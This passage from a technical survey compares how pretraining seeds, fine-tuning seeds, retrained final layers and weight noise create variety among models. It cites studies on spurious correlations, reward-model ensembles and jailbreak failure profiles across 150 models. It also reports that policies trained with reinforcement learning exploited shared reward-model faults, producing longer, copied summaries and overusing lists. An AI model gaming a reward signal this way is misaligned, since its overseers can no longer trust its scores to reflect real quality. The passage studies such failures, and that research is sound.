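Another possible reason is that the web-text branch of the 4-trillion-token model still refused about 85% of harmful requests on average after DPO, compared with about 57% for the early one, which left the safety text less room to help. If the safety text's share of training is what matters, scaling up will be hard. One percent of 4 trillion tokens is 40 billion, and the safety collection contained only 219 million, so a developer would have to repeat it more than 180 times or write much more.

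The surviving refusals did not make the safety-text branch simply safer. It also refused more harmless requests, and a classifier that judged the harmfulness of the answers found at most a weak difference between the two branches. The safety-text branch scored 0.9 points lower on four tests of general ability, so ordinary scores barely showed the difference in how the branches handled requests.

Still, the experiment shows how a data branch can help where a new seed may not. The developer can change the recipe by choosing data that targets a known fault, while a new seed only gives another sample of what the same recipe tends to produce. If the fault is unknown, a varied set of branches might help, though three of the five alternatives to ordinary web text did little or nothing for refusal here.

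The timing of the stress test also matters. Just after supervised fine-tuning, even a direct test of refusal would have slightly favored the web-text branch. A developer therefore has to put every branch through the rest of post-training before testing which candidate is better. If that includes a long reinforcement learning stage, it could take far more compute than training the branches.

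## Retrained final layers and random weight changes

Retraining a model's final layers or adding random noise to its weights takes so little compute that a developer could make thousands of candidates from one finished model. But these candidates have almost the same internal features as the original, so most of the variety among them has to come from how they use those features.

### Reweighting features the model already has

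The final layer is usually linear. If φ(x) is the list of features that the rest of the network computes from an input x, the output scores are

Wφ(x) + b,

where W and b are the final layer's weights. A network that relies on a misleading cue may have no features for the intended one, or it may have features for both and give the misleading one too much weight. A new W can correct the weighting but can't add features.

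Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found that the weighting is often the problem. Their main example is Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto photographs of land or water. In training, 95% of the birds appear on the matching background. An ordinary network scored 73.8% on its worst group, meaning the combination of bird and background that it handled worst. With the backgrounds replaced by plain gray, its lowest score was 93.7%, nearly the 94.7% of a network trained without the correlation. Another network, which saw no mismatched pictures in training at all, scored 38.4% with backgrounds and 94% without. Both could recognize the birds and were letting the background overrule them. (All these networks started from ImageNet pretraining, which probably supplied many of the features for birds.)

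Their remedy, deep feature reweighting, has three steps:

1. Train the network as usual.
2. Discard the final layer, and run a small labeled set with equal numbers from every group through the rest of the network.
3. Fit a new final layer to the resulting features by logistic regression.

The table gives their results in percent. "Full training" is Group DRO, which trains all the weights to lower the loss on the worst group and requires a group label for every training example.

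| Task | Worst group, ordinary | Worst group, new final layer | Worst group, full training | Average, ordinary | Average, new final layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 | 92.9 | 91.4 | 98.1 | 94.2 |
| CelebA (blond hair in photographs of faces) | 46.9 | 88.3 | 88.9 | 95.3 | 91.3 |
| MNLI (grouped by negation words) | 65.9 | 74.7 | 77.7 | 82.8 | 82.1 |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 55.6 | 70.1 | 69.9 | 92.1 | 87.2 |

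These were leading results in 2022. When choosing among candidates, the drop in average scores matters as much as the gains. The models with better worst-group scores would do worse on an ordinary held-out test, so they lie outside the set of equally good predictors that D'Amour and colleagues described. Waterbirds is closer to their example of surgical ink, where the cue does help on the training distribution. The retrained layer works because the developer supplies data in which the cue fails. Retraining also gives one better candidate rather than a varied pool, since the standard deviation of the worst-group score across five runs was about 1 point or less on every task.

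The same paper shows a limit of reweighting. Image classifiers tend to go by texture when texture and shape conflict, and a standard one went by shape only 21.4% of the time. Training only a new final layer on pictures with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on those pictures raised it to 81.4%.

In another test, each picture joined a handwritten 0 or 1 to a harder image, and in training both halves always matched the label. Networks trained from scratch used only the 0 or 1. When the harder image showed clothing or other digits, a new final layer could still classify it accurately from the network's features. When it showed a car or a truck, the new layer could not, unless at least 1% of the training pictures had mismatched halves. So a very simple cue with no exceptions can keep a network from forming usable features for a harder cue. Kirichenko and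 colleagues also point to later work in which the best layers to retrain depended on how the new data differed from the old.

### Heads that disagree on purpose

Reweighting requires the developer to know which cue is misleading. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) describes DivDis, a method that looks for alternative rules without that information. If the training pictures show cows only on grass and camels only on sand, a rule about the animal and a rule about the ground both fit perfectly. DivDis also needs unlabeled pictures from the new conditions, some of which show cows on sand or camels on grass.

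1. Attach two or more final layers (heads) to one network, and train each of them to predict the training labels.
2. At the same time, run the unlabeled pictures through the network and penalize the heads for giving statistically dependent answers. The heads can fit the labels and avoid the penalty by following different cues.
3. Find the unlabeled pictures on which the heads disagree most, label a few of them by hand, and keep the head that gets the most right.

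The penalty is the mutual information between the answers of each pair of heads,

I = Σ p(a, b) log₂ [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))],

where a and b run over the possible answers of the two heads and p(a, b) is how often that combination occurs on the unlabeled pictures. This is the KL divergence between the combinations that occur and those that independent heads would produce.

When both animals are equally common on both kinds of ground, an animal head and a ground head give each of the four combinations of answers a quarter of the time, so I = 0. Two animal heads always agree, so I = 1 bit. If one of them reversed all its answers, the two would disagree on every picture but still use the same feature, and I would still be 1 bit. This is why Lee and colleagues don't simply reward disagreement.

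The full loss for heads f₁, f₂ and so on is

Σ L_fit(fᵢ) + λ₁ Σ I(fᵢ, fⱼ) + λ₂ Σ L_mix(fᵢ),

where L_fit is the ordinary training loss and λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the other terms. L_mix penalizes a head whose answers on the unlabeled pictures depart from the expected mix of labels, so that it can't become independent by always giving the same answer.

Training with different random seeds was far worse than DivDis at finding the alternative rule. On a version of Waterbirds with no mismatched training pictures, two independently trained networks together scored 34.8% on the worst group. Choosing the better one with a few labels raised this only to 36.0%, while DivDis with two heads scored 82.4%. Two networks are a very small pool, but a much larger pool would have the same problem if nearly every seed leads to the background rule. In tests with such perfect correlations, DivDis with 4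 hand-labeled pictures beat last-layer retraining with 128.

DivDis even worked on pictures that paired digits with cars and trucks, scoring over 75% where standard methods did no better than guessing. This is probably because it trains the whole network along with the heads, so the penalty can push the network to form features for the vehicle. DivDis therefore changes more than the final layer, and each training step takes about twice the compute of an ordinary one. On a frozen base model, the same penalty could only separate features that were already there.

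The method also depends on the unlabeled data. If every camel in them also stands on sand, a head that uses the animal and one that uses the ground give identical answers, so the penalty steers training away from this useful pair. Results also vary by task. On the ordinary version of CelebA, DivDis scored 55.0% on the worst group. An older method scored 81.1% when its developers could tune it with group labels, but only 40.6% when they couldn't.

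### Heads that disagree by chance

Starting a new head from random weights is much simpler, and it produces some useful disagreement. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) compares three ways to vary fine-tunes of one base model: new random weights for the head, a new data order, and a random tenth of the training data. The aim is to estimate accuracy on new, unlabeled data.

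The estimate relies on a regularity called accuracy-on-the-line. For many kinds of new data, a model's accuracy there depends on its held-out accuracy through a straight line,

Φ⁻¹(accuracy on new data) = a × Φ⁻¹(held-out accuracy) + b,

where Φ⁻¹ is a transformation that stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. In a pool that is diverse enough, the rate at which two models agree follows the same line, with the same a and b. Agreement requires no labels, so one can estimate a and b from it and then calculate the accuracy.

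Only random heads made the two lines match reliably. With a new data order or a subset of the data, models agreed nearly as often on the new data as on held-out data, even though they were less accurate on the new data, because they made the same new mistakes. The table gives the average error of the resulting accuracy estimates, as a percentage of the true score.

| What varies | Corrupted pictures | Questions about Amazon reviews | Questions about Reddit posts | Sentence pairs from a new source |
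|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random heads | 14.6 | 6.3 | 3.5 | 11.7 |
| Data order | 37.0 | 10.3 | 9.6 | 15.4 |
| Data subset | 35.9 | 16.2 | 13.9 | 15.5 |

For the first column, the researchers trained only the head, on frozen CLIP features. For the other columns, they fine-tuned all the weights of small language models, and the choice of what to vary mattered less, much as in Dodge and colleagues' BERT runs.

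Random heads probably have an advantage because training adjusts a head slowly along features that barely vary in the training data. The random starting weights for those features remain largely unchanged, and they affect the answers when the features vary in new data. If so, the variety depends on stopping training early. With frozen features and a little weight decay, the usual loss for a linear head has a single minimum, so long training would make every head converge to the same weights.

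If accuracy on new data closely follows held-out accuracy along a straight line, the model with the best held-out score is usually the best on the new data too, so a stress test of accuracy adds little information for choosing a candidate. Random heads get different questions right, but about the same number. Even language models with different pretraining, including GPT-2, OPT and Llama 2, fell on one line. Stress tests aimed at a particular shortcut can break the pattern, as HANS did for the 100 BERT models of McCoy and colleagues.

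### Ten reward heads on one model

Reward models usually have a linear head that outputs a single score, so it is easy to attach several heads. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) partly trained a 2-billion-weight model with one reward head, then added nine more. They froze everything except the ten heads, which had 2,048 weights each, and trained those on about 50,000 human and machine preferences between responses. On the same four chips, the initial training took 51 hours and training the ten heads took 7.

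The heads gave quite different scores to the same response. The variance of their scores averaged more than 4 on each of four test sets, or a standard deviation of about 2 points. In the usual kind of reward model, a lead of 2 points means an 88% chance that people prefer the higher-scoring response. The gap between a preferred and a rejected response also varied from head to head, so the heads didn't just differ by a constant.

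The heads could still differ mostly in scale. If one head's scores were exactly double another's, both variances would be large, but the two heads would rank the responses identically. Much of the disagreement may also come from their random initial weights. The heads trained for 2,060 steps at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, and their optimizer changes each weight by roughly the learning rate per step, so a weight could move by only about 0.02. Layers with 2,048 inputs commonly start with random weights of about that size.

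Banerjee and colleagues call the models "independently trained", which is true of the heads but not of the features they share. Disagreement between the heads can still indicate some errors. In reinforcement learning on GPT-2, Banerjee and colleagues penalized departures from the original model more strongly where the heads disagreed. The estimated risk of ending up worse than the original fell from 29% to 5%, although the penalty was probably also stronger overall than in the comparison runs. But disagreement between heads on one frozen model can't reveal an error built into its features. Gleave and Irving suspected a similar problem in their ensembles, even though they fine-tuned every weight.

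### Noise added to the weights

Gan and Isola do without training altogether. They add random Gaussian noise to all the weights θ of a pretrained model and test the altered copy. The share of copies that improve the score s on some task by at least m is

δ(m) = P[s(θ + σε) ≥ s(θ) + m],

where ε holds one standard normal number per weight and σ sets the size of the noise. Among Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights, this share grew with size for several values of m, including a gain of 5 percentage points. The altered copies of larger models also had higher spectral discordance across seven tasks, meaning that their rankings differed more from task to task. Gan and Isola conclude that large pretrained models are surrounded by specialists, though test noise could account for some of the discordance.

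In a toy experiment, Gan and Isola pretrained small networks to continue curves, then added noise to the weights. The noise led to many kinds of continuation when the pretraining data included waves, straight lines and steps, but changed almost nothing when the data included only straight lines. This suggests that the variety comes from alternatives already in the pretraining data, which the noise brings out.

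To use the specialists, Gan and Isola test up to 5,000 noisy copies on a small set of examples, keep the best 50 and let them vote on each answer. This mostly matched or beat reinforcement learning with the same training compute. But the best single copy did much worse than the vote, and a developer who wants to deploy one model would get only that copy. Training a single model to imitate the 50 kept most of the gain on grade-school mathematics, but this blends the specialists instead of choosing one.

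Some of the improvement is also superficial. In one test, voting among copies of a 3-billion-weight model gave 86.7% accuracy on grade-school mathematics. Of that, 19.0 points came from questions the original model had solved but answered in the wrong format, and 12.3 points came from questions it had got wrong.

### The same gains from a frozen model

Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced the gains and then removed the noise from the weights. First they altered only one of the model's many layers, which already gave much of the improvement. Then they froze the model completely. For each candidate, they drew one random number per token in the vocabulary and added it to the model's score for that token, using the same numbers at every step and for every prompt. The probability of token v then changes to

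pᵢ(v) ∝ p(v) × exp(σεᵢᵥ),

where εᵢᵥ is candidate i's random number for that token. Each candidate therefore has fixed preferences for some words over others. Selection and voting work as before.

The table gives accuracy in percent for a 7-billion-weight OLMo model, with 50 votes per question. The researchers chose the voters from 5,000 candidates for the weight noise and from 1,000 for the output bias. The last column gives the accuracy of a vote among ordinary random samples from the unaltered model, with no selection.

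| Test | Original model | Noise in all weights | Fixed output bias | Ordinary samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown (number puzzle) | 66.6 | 91.7 | 90.7 | 92.1 |
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 87.5 | 89.8 | 91.9 | 89.4 |
| MATH-500 | 63.3 | 80.7 | 81.3 | 77.7 |
| OlympiadBench | 38.0 | 48.3 | 52.5 | 49.8 |
| MBPP (programming) | 64.3 | 76.1 | 73.2 | 74.4 |
| USPTO (chemical reactions) | 28.6 | 42.6 | 42.7 | 36.3 |

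With 5,000 candidates to choose from, the two methods were statistically indistinguishable on 22 of 28 model-task combinations, and each was better on three. On USPTO, part of the output bias's gain came from choosing the most common reaction class more often.

The last column gives the strongest reason to doubt that there is a varied pool near the pretrained weights. On most of these tests, voting over 50 answers from one model did about as well as voting over answers from 50 selected copies, so the gain from voting is weak evidence that the candidates differ. Selection did help weaker models. It requires candidates that persist, because a fixed bias that works well on the examples can also work well on later questions. Ordinary sampling draws new random numbers every time, so there is nothing to select.

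Dufour and colleagues' explanation is that a small change in the weights affects the output scores approximately in proportion to its size, so weight noise acts mainly as noise in the outputs. At the noise scale they used, σ = 0.001, this approximation correctly predicted 89.7% of the changes in the model's preferred token, but only 47% at 0.004 and 25% at 0.006. Gan and Isola measured the density of specialists at 0.005, though in other models, and their trend extends to 32 billion weights, while Dufour and colleagues stopped at 7 billion. The reply therefore accounts for most of the gains in accuracy but leaves open whether larger noise in larger models produces real specialists.

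The image experiments are closer to a stress test. On Waterbirds, a frozen image model with 6.7 billion weights scored 78.9% on the worst group. Adding noise to its weights and fitting a new final layer to each altered copy raised that by 0.3 points, even with the best ten copies voting. Adding random biases to the two class scores, which only moves the threshold between the classes, raised it by 5.0 points. A simple formula that corrects how often the model predicts each class did equally well. On satellite pictures from the worst-scoring region, weight noise gained 1.0 point and output biases gained 6.2. If noise near the pretrained weights created better features for unusual pictures, fitting new final layers should have produced larger gains.

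### Accuracy and behavior

Better accuracy on puzzles doesn't show that the models in a pool have different dispositions. A fixed output bias could plausibly change how often a model refuses requests, since refusals tend to open with the same few words. But the bias is the same for harmful and harmless requests, so any better judgment about which ones to refuse would have to come from the frozen model.

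Gröger and colleagues searched directly for behaviors by repeating Gan and Isola's procedure on 18 models, with 300 noisy copies at several noise levels. They kept the 20 copies that scored best on one set of prompts and checked them on another. On grade-school mathematics, they found copies with a lasting improvement in 12 models. They also searched for nine behaviors, such as answering in a given language, persona or format, but found any of them in only 8 models, and three appeared in no model. The search was more likely to succeed for behaviors that many different internal changes could produce, but even in the most favorable quarter of cases it succeeded only 17% of the time.

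This search was small and looked for large changes in behavior. The nine behaviors did not include refusing harmful requests, and noise might more easily shift a tendency the model already has. Still, a developer shouldn't assume that noise that often improves a test score will also produce a wide choice of behaviors.

### What a new head can't supply

If a frozen model gives two inputs the same features, no head on that model can separate them. When φ(x) = φ(x′), Wφ(x) + b is the same for both inputs, whatever W and b are. An output bias can't separate them either, because it only changes b. If the features differ only slightly, a head can separate the inputs by using large weights, but those also amplify irrelevant differences, and the developer needs more labeled examples to find the right weights. Weight noise changes φ, but on the image tests it didn't produce features that helped.

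Gröger and colleagues adapted early checkpoints of a 7-billion-weight OLMo model with both their constant shift (one learned vector per layer) and LoRA. After 9 billion tokens of pretraining, a constant shift could make the model write in only 7 or 8 of 42 non-Latin scripts, while LoRA could do so in 40 or more. By 105 billion tokens, the two did about equally well. LoRA fine-tuning could therefore fill gaps in pretraining that a constant shift could not. On difficult question-answering tasks, neither method did better than always giving the most common answer until about 105 billion tokens.

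A developer who knows the fault can check for this limit by collecting labeled examples in which the misleading cue fails and fitting a new head to them, which takes little compute. If the head does well on fresh examples, the model already has the necessary features, and replacing the final layer may be enough. If it does badly even with plenty of examples, the model probably doesn't represent the feature in a form that a linear layer can use. Trying more random heads would then waste effort, and the developer would have to train deeper layers or start from another base model, since separate pretraining runs can form somewhat different features.

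## Experiments that vary pretraining and fine-tuning seeds together

Studies that repeat both pretraining and fine-tuning differ on which stage adds more variety, and the answer seems to depend mostly on which behavior the researchers measured.

### Text classifiers on ordinary examples and stress tests

The best evidence that fine-tuning matters more comes from Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?* They pretrained BERT ten times at each of five sizes and fine-tuned every copy five times on each of three tasks. The tasks were MNLI (sentence pairs), QQP (question pairs), and judging whether a passage from a film review is positive.

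For each held-out example, the study recorded whether each model got it right, then split the variation into differences between fine-tunes of the same base model and differences between base models. The table shows the results for MNLI.

| BERT size | Disagreement, same base model | Disagreement, different base models | Fine-tuning variance | Pretraining variance | Pretraining's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
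| Mini | 7.2% | 10.7% | 0.036 | 0.017 | 32% |
| Small | 7.2% | 10.7% | 0.036 | 0.017 | 32% |
| Medium | 8.0% | 10.7% | 0.040 | 0.014 | 26% |
| Base | 8.5% | 10.6% | 0.043 | 0.010 | 19% |
| Large | 8.6% | 10.1% | 0.043 | 0.007 | 14% |

The disagreement rates are consistent with the variances, because two independent right-or-wrong results with variance v differ with probability 2v. For the largest BERT, 2 × 0.043 gives the 8.6% in the second column.

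A new pretraining run added little disagreement here. The largest models disagreed on 10.1% of pairs when fine-tuned from different pretraining runs and on 8.6% when fine-tuned from the same one. Across the three tasks and two ways of scoring the answers, fine-tuning variance was 2 to 8 times as large as pretraining variance. Overall accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.2 or 0.3 points, so the seeds changed which examples a model got right much more than how many.

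Those results all came from ordinary held-out examples. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* also uses stress tests. It covers five pretraining runs of a BERT the same size as Zhong's largest, with 20 fine-tunes of each run per task. The figures below come from applying the formula for variance shares to the paper's F statistics.

| Test | F | Pretraining variance ÷ fine-tuning variance | Pretraining's share |
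|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, same genres as the training data | 1.71 | 0.04 | 3% |
| MNLI, other genres | 20.18 | 0.96 | 49% |
| HANS (word-overlap shortcuts) | 4.95 | 0.20 | 16% |
| Numerical reasoning | 12.02 | 0.55 | 36% |
| Added negation | 19.62 | 0.93 | 48% |
| Spelling errors | 25.11 | 1.21 | 55% |
| Gender bias, sentence similarity | 9.66 | 0.43 | 30% |
| Gender bias, pronouns | 7.91 | 0.35 | 26% |

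The first row agrees with Zhong's results. On the 12 MNLI stress tests, though, pretraining's share ranged from 16% to 55%, with a median of about a third, and exceeded half on only one version of the spelling test. Both stages add variety on unfamiliar inputs, so a pool of fine-tunes from one base model would lack a substantial part of that variety.

The largest pretraining share in the study, 71%, is for accuracy at working out whom a pronoun refers to, but all 100 models scored between 96.0% and 96.5% on that task. Gender bias on the same task has a much smaller pretraining share but varied far more between models. D'Amour and colleagues measured it as the correlation between a model's gender associations for each occupation and the real share of women in that occupation. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51.

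With only five pretraining runs, these shares are very uncertain. If the scores were normally distributed, the 95% interval for pretraining's share would run from 3% to 67% on HANS and from 27% to 91% on spelling errors. D'Amour and colleagues warn that the usual assumptions behind such calculations probably don't hold for their data, so these intervals are rough. The order of the stress tests in the table could easily change with five new base models.

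Before any fine-tuning, the five base models' scores spanned 3.35 points on a benchmark that measures both sensible language and avoidance of social stereotypes. The top six models on the benchmark's public leaderboard at the time spanned a smaller range, even though they differed in size, design and training data.

### Reward models with the same parent

At each model size, Eisenstein and colleagues fine-tuned each of their five T5 base models five times, giving 25 reward models per task. The 25 had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary held-out comparisons, with standard deviations of about a point or less. The researchers then used each reward model to pick the best of several outputs from another language model.

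When two reward models fine-tuned from different base models each selected the best of 16 outputs, they disagreed more than half the time, both for summaries and for an assistant's replies. As expected, other reward models gave the selected output a lower score than the model that selected it did. But those fine-tuned from the same base model as the selecting model scored it higher than those fine-tuned from a different one. Reward models that shared a base model evidently also shared some of the errors that gave poor outputs high scores.

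This affected the quality of the chosen outputs. A larger reward model compared chosen summaries with ordinary ones from the same language model, and preferred the chosen summary at these rates:

| What picks the summary | Preferred over an ordinary summary |
|---|---|
| One reward model, on average | 85.3% |
| Average of five with the same parent | 87.3% |
| Average of five with different parents | 90.0% |

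Five fine-tunes of one base model gave a little over two fifths of the gain from five separate pretraining runs. The larger reward model was trained on the same human preferences as the smaller ones and might share their errors, so Eisenstein and colleagues also used a general language model as the judge. With this judge, the advantage of separate pretraining held for summaries, but there was no significant difference between the two kinds of ensemble for the assistant's replies.

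The advantage nearly disappeared on a third task, which rewarded summaries for being consistent with their source. The researchers suspect that every reward model, whichever of the five base models it started from, gave high scores to very short summaries, which contain little that could be wrong.

Other faults persisted despite separate pretraining. When reinforcement learning used the average of five reward models fine-tuned from different pretrained models, summaries became twice as long and copied much more of the source text. Summaries from models trained for consistency contained many fewer numbers. Each of the five reward models led to similar changes when used alone. This suggests that the cause was something they shared, such as the human preferences or the pretraining text, so a sixth seed would probably have had the same faults.

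The assistant's overuse of lists may be different. About 8% of the replies in the preference data contained a list. Reinforcement learning raised the share to roughly half with three of the five reward models, and also with the average of all five. The other two apparently had less of this fault, so a developer who tested for lists could have picked one of them.

### Which prompts a model fails on, and how often

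The jailbreak study by Chang and colleagues is the largest experiment of this kind on language models. Its 150 models cover 25 corpora, with three pretraining seeds for each corpus and two post-training seeds for each base model. The table gives the average correlation between two models' profiles on 3,212 harmful prompts, corrected for sampling noise.

| What the two models have in common | Correlation | 95% interval |
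|---|---|---|
| Same pretraining run | 0.984 | 0.982–0.985 |
| Same corpus, different pretraining run | 0.811 | 0.804–0.817 |
| Different corpus and pretraining run | 0.779 | 0.766–0.788 |

Changing the post-training seed hardly affects which prompts a model fails on. A new pretraining run lowers the correlation between two models' failures by 0.173, and changing the corpus as well lowers it by only another 0.032. The correlations followed the same order in all 25 corpora, and a new pretraining run always lowered the correlation by at least 0.145. On one corpus, Chang and colleagues replaced the safety examples with examples from other public sources and found nearly the same drop.

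The profiles are distinctive enough to identify the pretraining run. For each model with one post-training seed, the researchers looked for the closest profile among 75 models with the other seed. The closest profile belonged to the model with the same parent every time, and 98% of the time when they used only 50 random prompts. Identifying the corpus was much harder. When the reference profiles did not include a model's pretraining run, the same method identified the right corpus in 24 of 50 cases.

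When a model complied with a prompt at least nine times in ten, another model post-trained from the same base did so too in 75.0% of cases, compared with 60.9% for a model from a different pretraining run on the same corpus. A model from a new pretraining run therefore usually has the same weakness, but is more likely to avoid it than one that was only post-trained again.

The variance in the average failure rate, which ignores where the failures occur, splits quite differently. The corpus accounted for 49% (interval 12–70%), the base model for 32% (16–59%) and the post-training seed for 19% (11–37%). These intervals are wide. Treating the drops in correlation as shares of variance allows a rough comparison.

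| Source of difference | Which prompts a model fails on | Average failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 14% | 49% |
| Pretraining run | 78% | 32% |
| Post-training seed | 7% | 19% |

A developer who has already settled on a corpus can leave out the first row. The pretraining run then accounts for 92% of the remaining variance in the pattern of failures but only 63% of that in the average rate.

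If average rates follow a bell curve, varying only the post-training seed gives a standard deviation about 0.61 times that of full reruns. By the best-of-N formula, picking the best of a hundred post-trainings of one base model would then lower the failure rate about as much as picking the best of ten full runs. In this experiment, pretraining took about 745 hours on one H200 chip, and each round of post-training and testing took about 32. The hundred post-trainings would need about 3,900 chip-hours, including the one pretraining run, compared with 7,800 for ten full runs. The intervals are wide, so the number of post-trainings needed to match ten full runs could be far from a hundred.

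Repeating post-training is much less promising when the fault is on particular prompts. If the profiles vary about equally, the typical difference between two models on one prompt is proportional to √(1 − r). The difference between models with the same parent is then √(0.016/0.189), or 0.29, times the difference between separate runs. At that ratio, matching ten full runs would take millions of post-training seeds, but this estimate assumes a bell curve, which poorly describes the failure rate on a single prompt.

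Choosing a corpus also requires several base models. When Chang and colleagues compared two corpora using one model from each, the corpora ranked in the opposite order from their average failure rates across all models 23.4% of the time. Estimating a corpus's average failure rate from a single model has a standard error of 3.44 points. Averaging three base models, each post-trained once, reduces this to 1.99.

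### Running the same seed again

Two pretraining runs differ even with the same seed. Chang and colleagues pretrained one of the released models twice more with identical starting weights, data and data order, then gave the copies the usual post-training.

Models from the three same-seed runs correlated at 0.844, much closer to the 0.814 for runs with different seeds than to the 0.985 for models from one run on that corpus. If the seed determined the result, they should have correlated at about 0.985 too. In short test runs with the same seed, the weights differed after a single step, probably because the chips add numbers in an unpredictable order, which changes the rounding. After 100 steps the weights were about 2% apart. By the end of full training, the distance between same-seed models was 94% of the distance between models with different seeds.

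The new runs used different chips and software from the original, but that doesn't seem to explain the result, since they correlated with each other (0.851) about as strongly as with the original (0.839 and 0.842). The slightly higher correlation between runs that share a seed may be partly luck, because the corpus has only three released base models and the correlations between them range from 0.793 to 0.833. On harmless prompts, the same-seed runs were less alike than runs with different seeds.

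Sharing only one part of the seed made no detectable difference either. Chang and colleagues trained two more models, each combining the starting weights of one released run with the data order of another. The correlation was 0.822 for pairs that shared only one of these and 0.823 for pairs that shared neither.

Developers therefore can't rely on a recorded seed to recreate a good base model. They have to keep the weights, unless they make every operation on the chips repeatable, which was not tried in these runs. Post-training is easier to reproduce. In one check, repeating it with the same seed changed the weights far less than using a new seed did, and the refusals were almost identical.

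### Base models that fine-tuning seldom rescues

Yang and Park pretrained 278 base models, far more than any other study here. They could train so many because the models were tiny, with only six layers each. They used the synthetic task with angles between cities, where the stress test mixes the two regions. The score is the share of answers within 10 degrees of the correct angle.

The 278 models ended pretraining with losses within 5% of one another. After fine-tuning, the median model got 89% of ordinary questions right, but stress-test scores ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Only 15 models reached 0.30. Choosing by pretraining loss would barely have helped find them, because the 27 models with the lowest loss included only two of the 15.

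The table gives the scores from fine-tuning each of seven base models with 14 data orders. The rows are arranged by the group each base model fell into after its first fine-tune.

| Base model's group | Lowest score | Median | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.336 | 0.392 | 0.446 |
| Good | 0.315 | 0.342 | 0.355 |
| Borderline | 0.169 | 0.228 | 0.347 |
| Borderline | 0.139 | 0.231 | 0.308 |
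| Borderline | 0.093 | 0.129 | 0.308 |
| Poor | 0.049 | 0.060 | 0.098 |
| Poor | 0.066 | 0.084 | 0.098 |

A lucky fine-tuning seed can bring a borderline base model most of the way to the performance of a good one. The two poor models never got above 0.10 in 28 attempts. Since 216 of the 278 base models were in the poor group, a developer with only one base model would probably have had one that more fine-tuning could not fix.

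Pretraining accounts for 90% of the variance in this table, but that overstates its usual importance because the researchers picked the seven models to cover the whole range. In a second experiment, with 43 random base models and ten fine-tunes of each, pretraining accounted for 74%. This is probably the most precise estimate of a variance share in these studies, although it comes from the least realistic models.

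Yang and Park also could not trace the good results to lucky starting weights or a lucky data order. They paired the starting weights of each of ten runs with the data orders of the other nine and pretrained all 90 new combinations. A run's original score was practically useless for predicting how well its starting weights did with other data orders, or how well its data order did with other starting weights.

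### Copying a base model's features

Yang and Park then tested whether the internal features formed in pretraining caused the difference. They first gave the network's layers the true coordinates of every city as extra input throughout pretraining and fine-tuning, and the average stress-test score rose from 0.17 to 0.90. When they supplied the coordinates of the wrong cities instead, the score stayed at 0.17, so the gain came from the correct coordinates.

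They then copied features from a good base model into a poor one in two steps:

1. Continue pretraining the poor model on ordinary text, with a penalty on the squared difference between its fifth-layer features and those of the good model.
2. Fine-tune it on the angle task with the penalty still in place.

This raised two poor models from below 0.10 to 0.28 and 0.27. Training them to imitate the good model's output on the same pretraining text left both at 0.07, even though their predictions became more like the good model's. Evidently, two base models can agree closely on ordinary text and still differ in how well they can perform after fine-tuning. This is a reason not to judge a pool by how closely its models agree before fine-tuning.

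Yang and Park ran a similar experiment on real language models. They fine-tuned the ten public seeds of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, once each, on facts about invented people, such as which city each person lives in and which country the city is in. In the stress test, the models had to name the country for people about whom they had never seen that question. Scores ranged from 0.21 to 0.32 across the 160M models and from 0.30 to 0.54 across the 410M models.

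Copying features from a late layer of a better model raised the worst 160-million-weight model from 0.222 to 0.403. Most of the improvement came from the better model, because holding the weak model close to its own original features gave only 0.256. Copying an early layer did no better than this control. As a low-compute source of candidates, the method is limited because it needs a good base model to copy from, and in the city experiment the copies scored well below the best originals.

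### Swapping the fine-tuning data

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, studied cognitive biases, systematic errors of judgment that psychologists have described in people. One example is anchoring, in which an irrelevant number in a question shifts the answer. They measured 32 such biases by comparing a model's answers with and without the misleading element.

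The experiment used two base models, OLMo with 7 billion weights and T5 with 11 billion, and fine-tuned each on two collections of instructions, with three seeds per combination. The models' biases grouped more clearly by base model than by instruction collection, which suggests that the biases didn't come mainly from the instructions. On a scale where 0 means no grouping and 1 means perfectly separate groups, grouping by base model scored 0.104 and grouping by instructions scored 0.028. Both groupings are weak, and only the grouping by base model was statistically significant on this measure. Fully fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 and Mistral showed the same pattern.

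New fine-tuning seeds changed individual biases, and some were near zero with one seed and much larger with another. Even when averaged over three seeds, the biases correlated only moderately with those of the developers' own fine-tuned versions (0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5).

These results are consistent with those of Chang and colleagues, but they don't measure the effect of a pretraining seed. OLMo and T5 differ in design, size and corpus, and the study included only one pretraining run of each. Itzhak and colleagues also used LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights and may keep a model closer to its pretrained state than full fine-tuning would. The experiment is good evidence that switching to another base model can change biases that new instructions leave in place. We don't know how much a second pretraining run of OLMo would change them.

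### What could reconcile the results

The table collects pretraining's share of the variance from the studies that allow such a calculation, with the corpus held fixed.

| Study | Behavior | Pretraining runs × fine-tunes of each | Pretraining's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| D'Amour and colleagues | Accuracy on ordinary MNLI pairs | 5 × 20 | 3% |
| Zhong and colleagues | Which ordinary MNLI pairs a model gets right | 10 × 5 at each size | 14–32% |
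| D'Amour and colleagues | Accuracy on 12 stress tests | 5 × 20 | 16–55% |
| Chang and colleagues | Average rate of failing to refuse | 75 × 2 | 63% |
| Yang and Park | Accuracy on mixed regions | 43 × 10 | 74% |
| Chang and colleagues | Which harmful prompts a model fails on | 75 × 2 | 92% |

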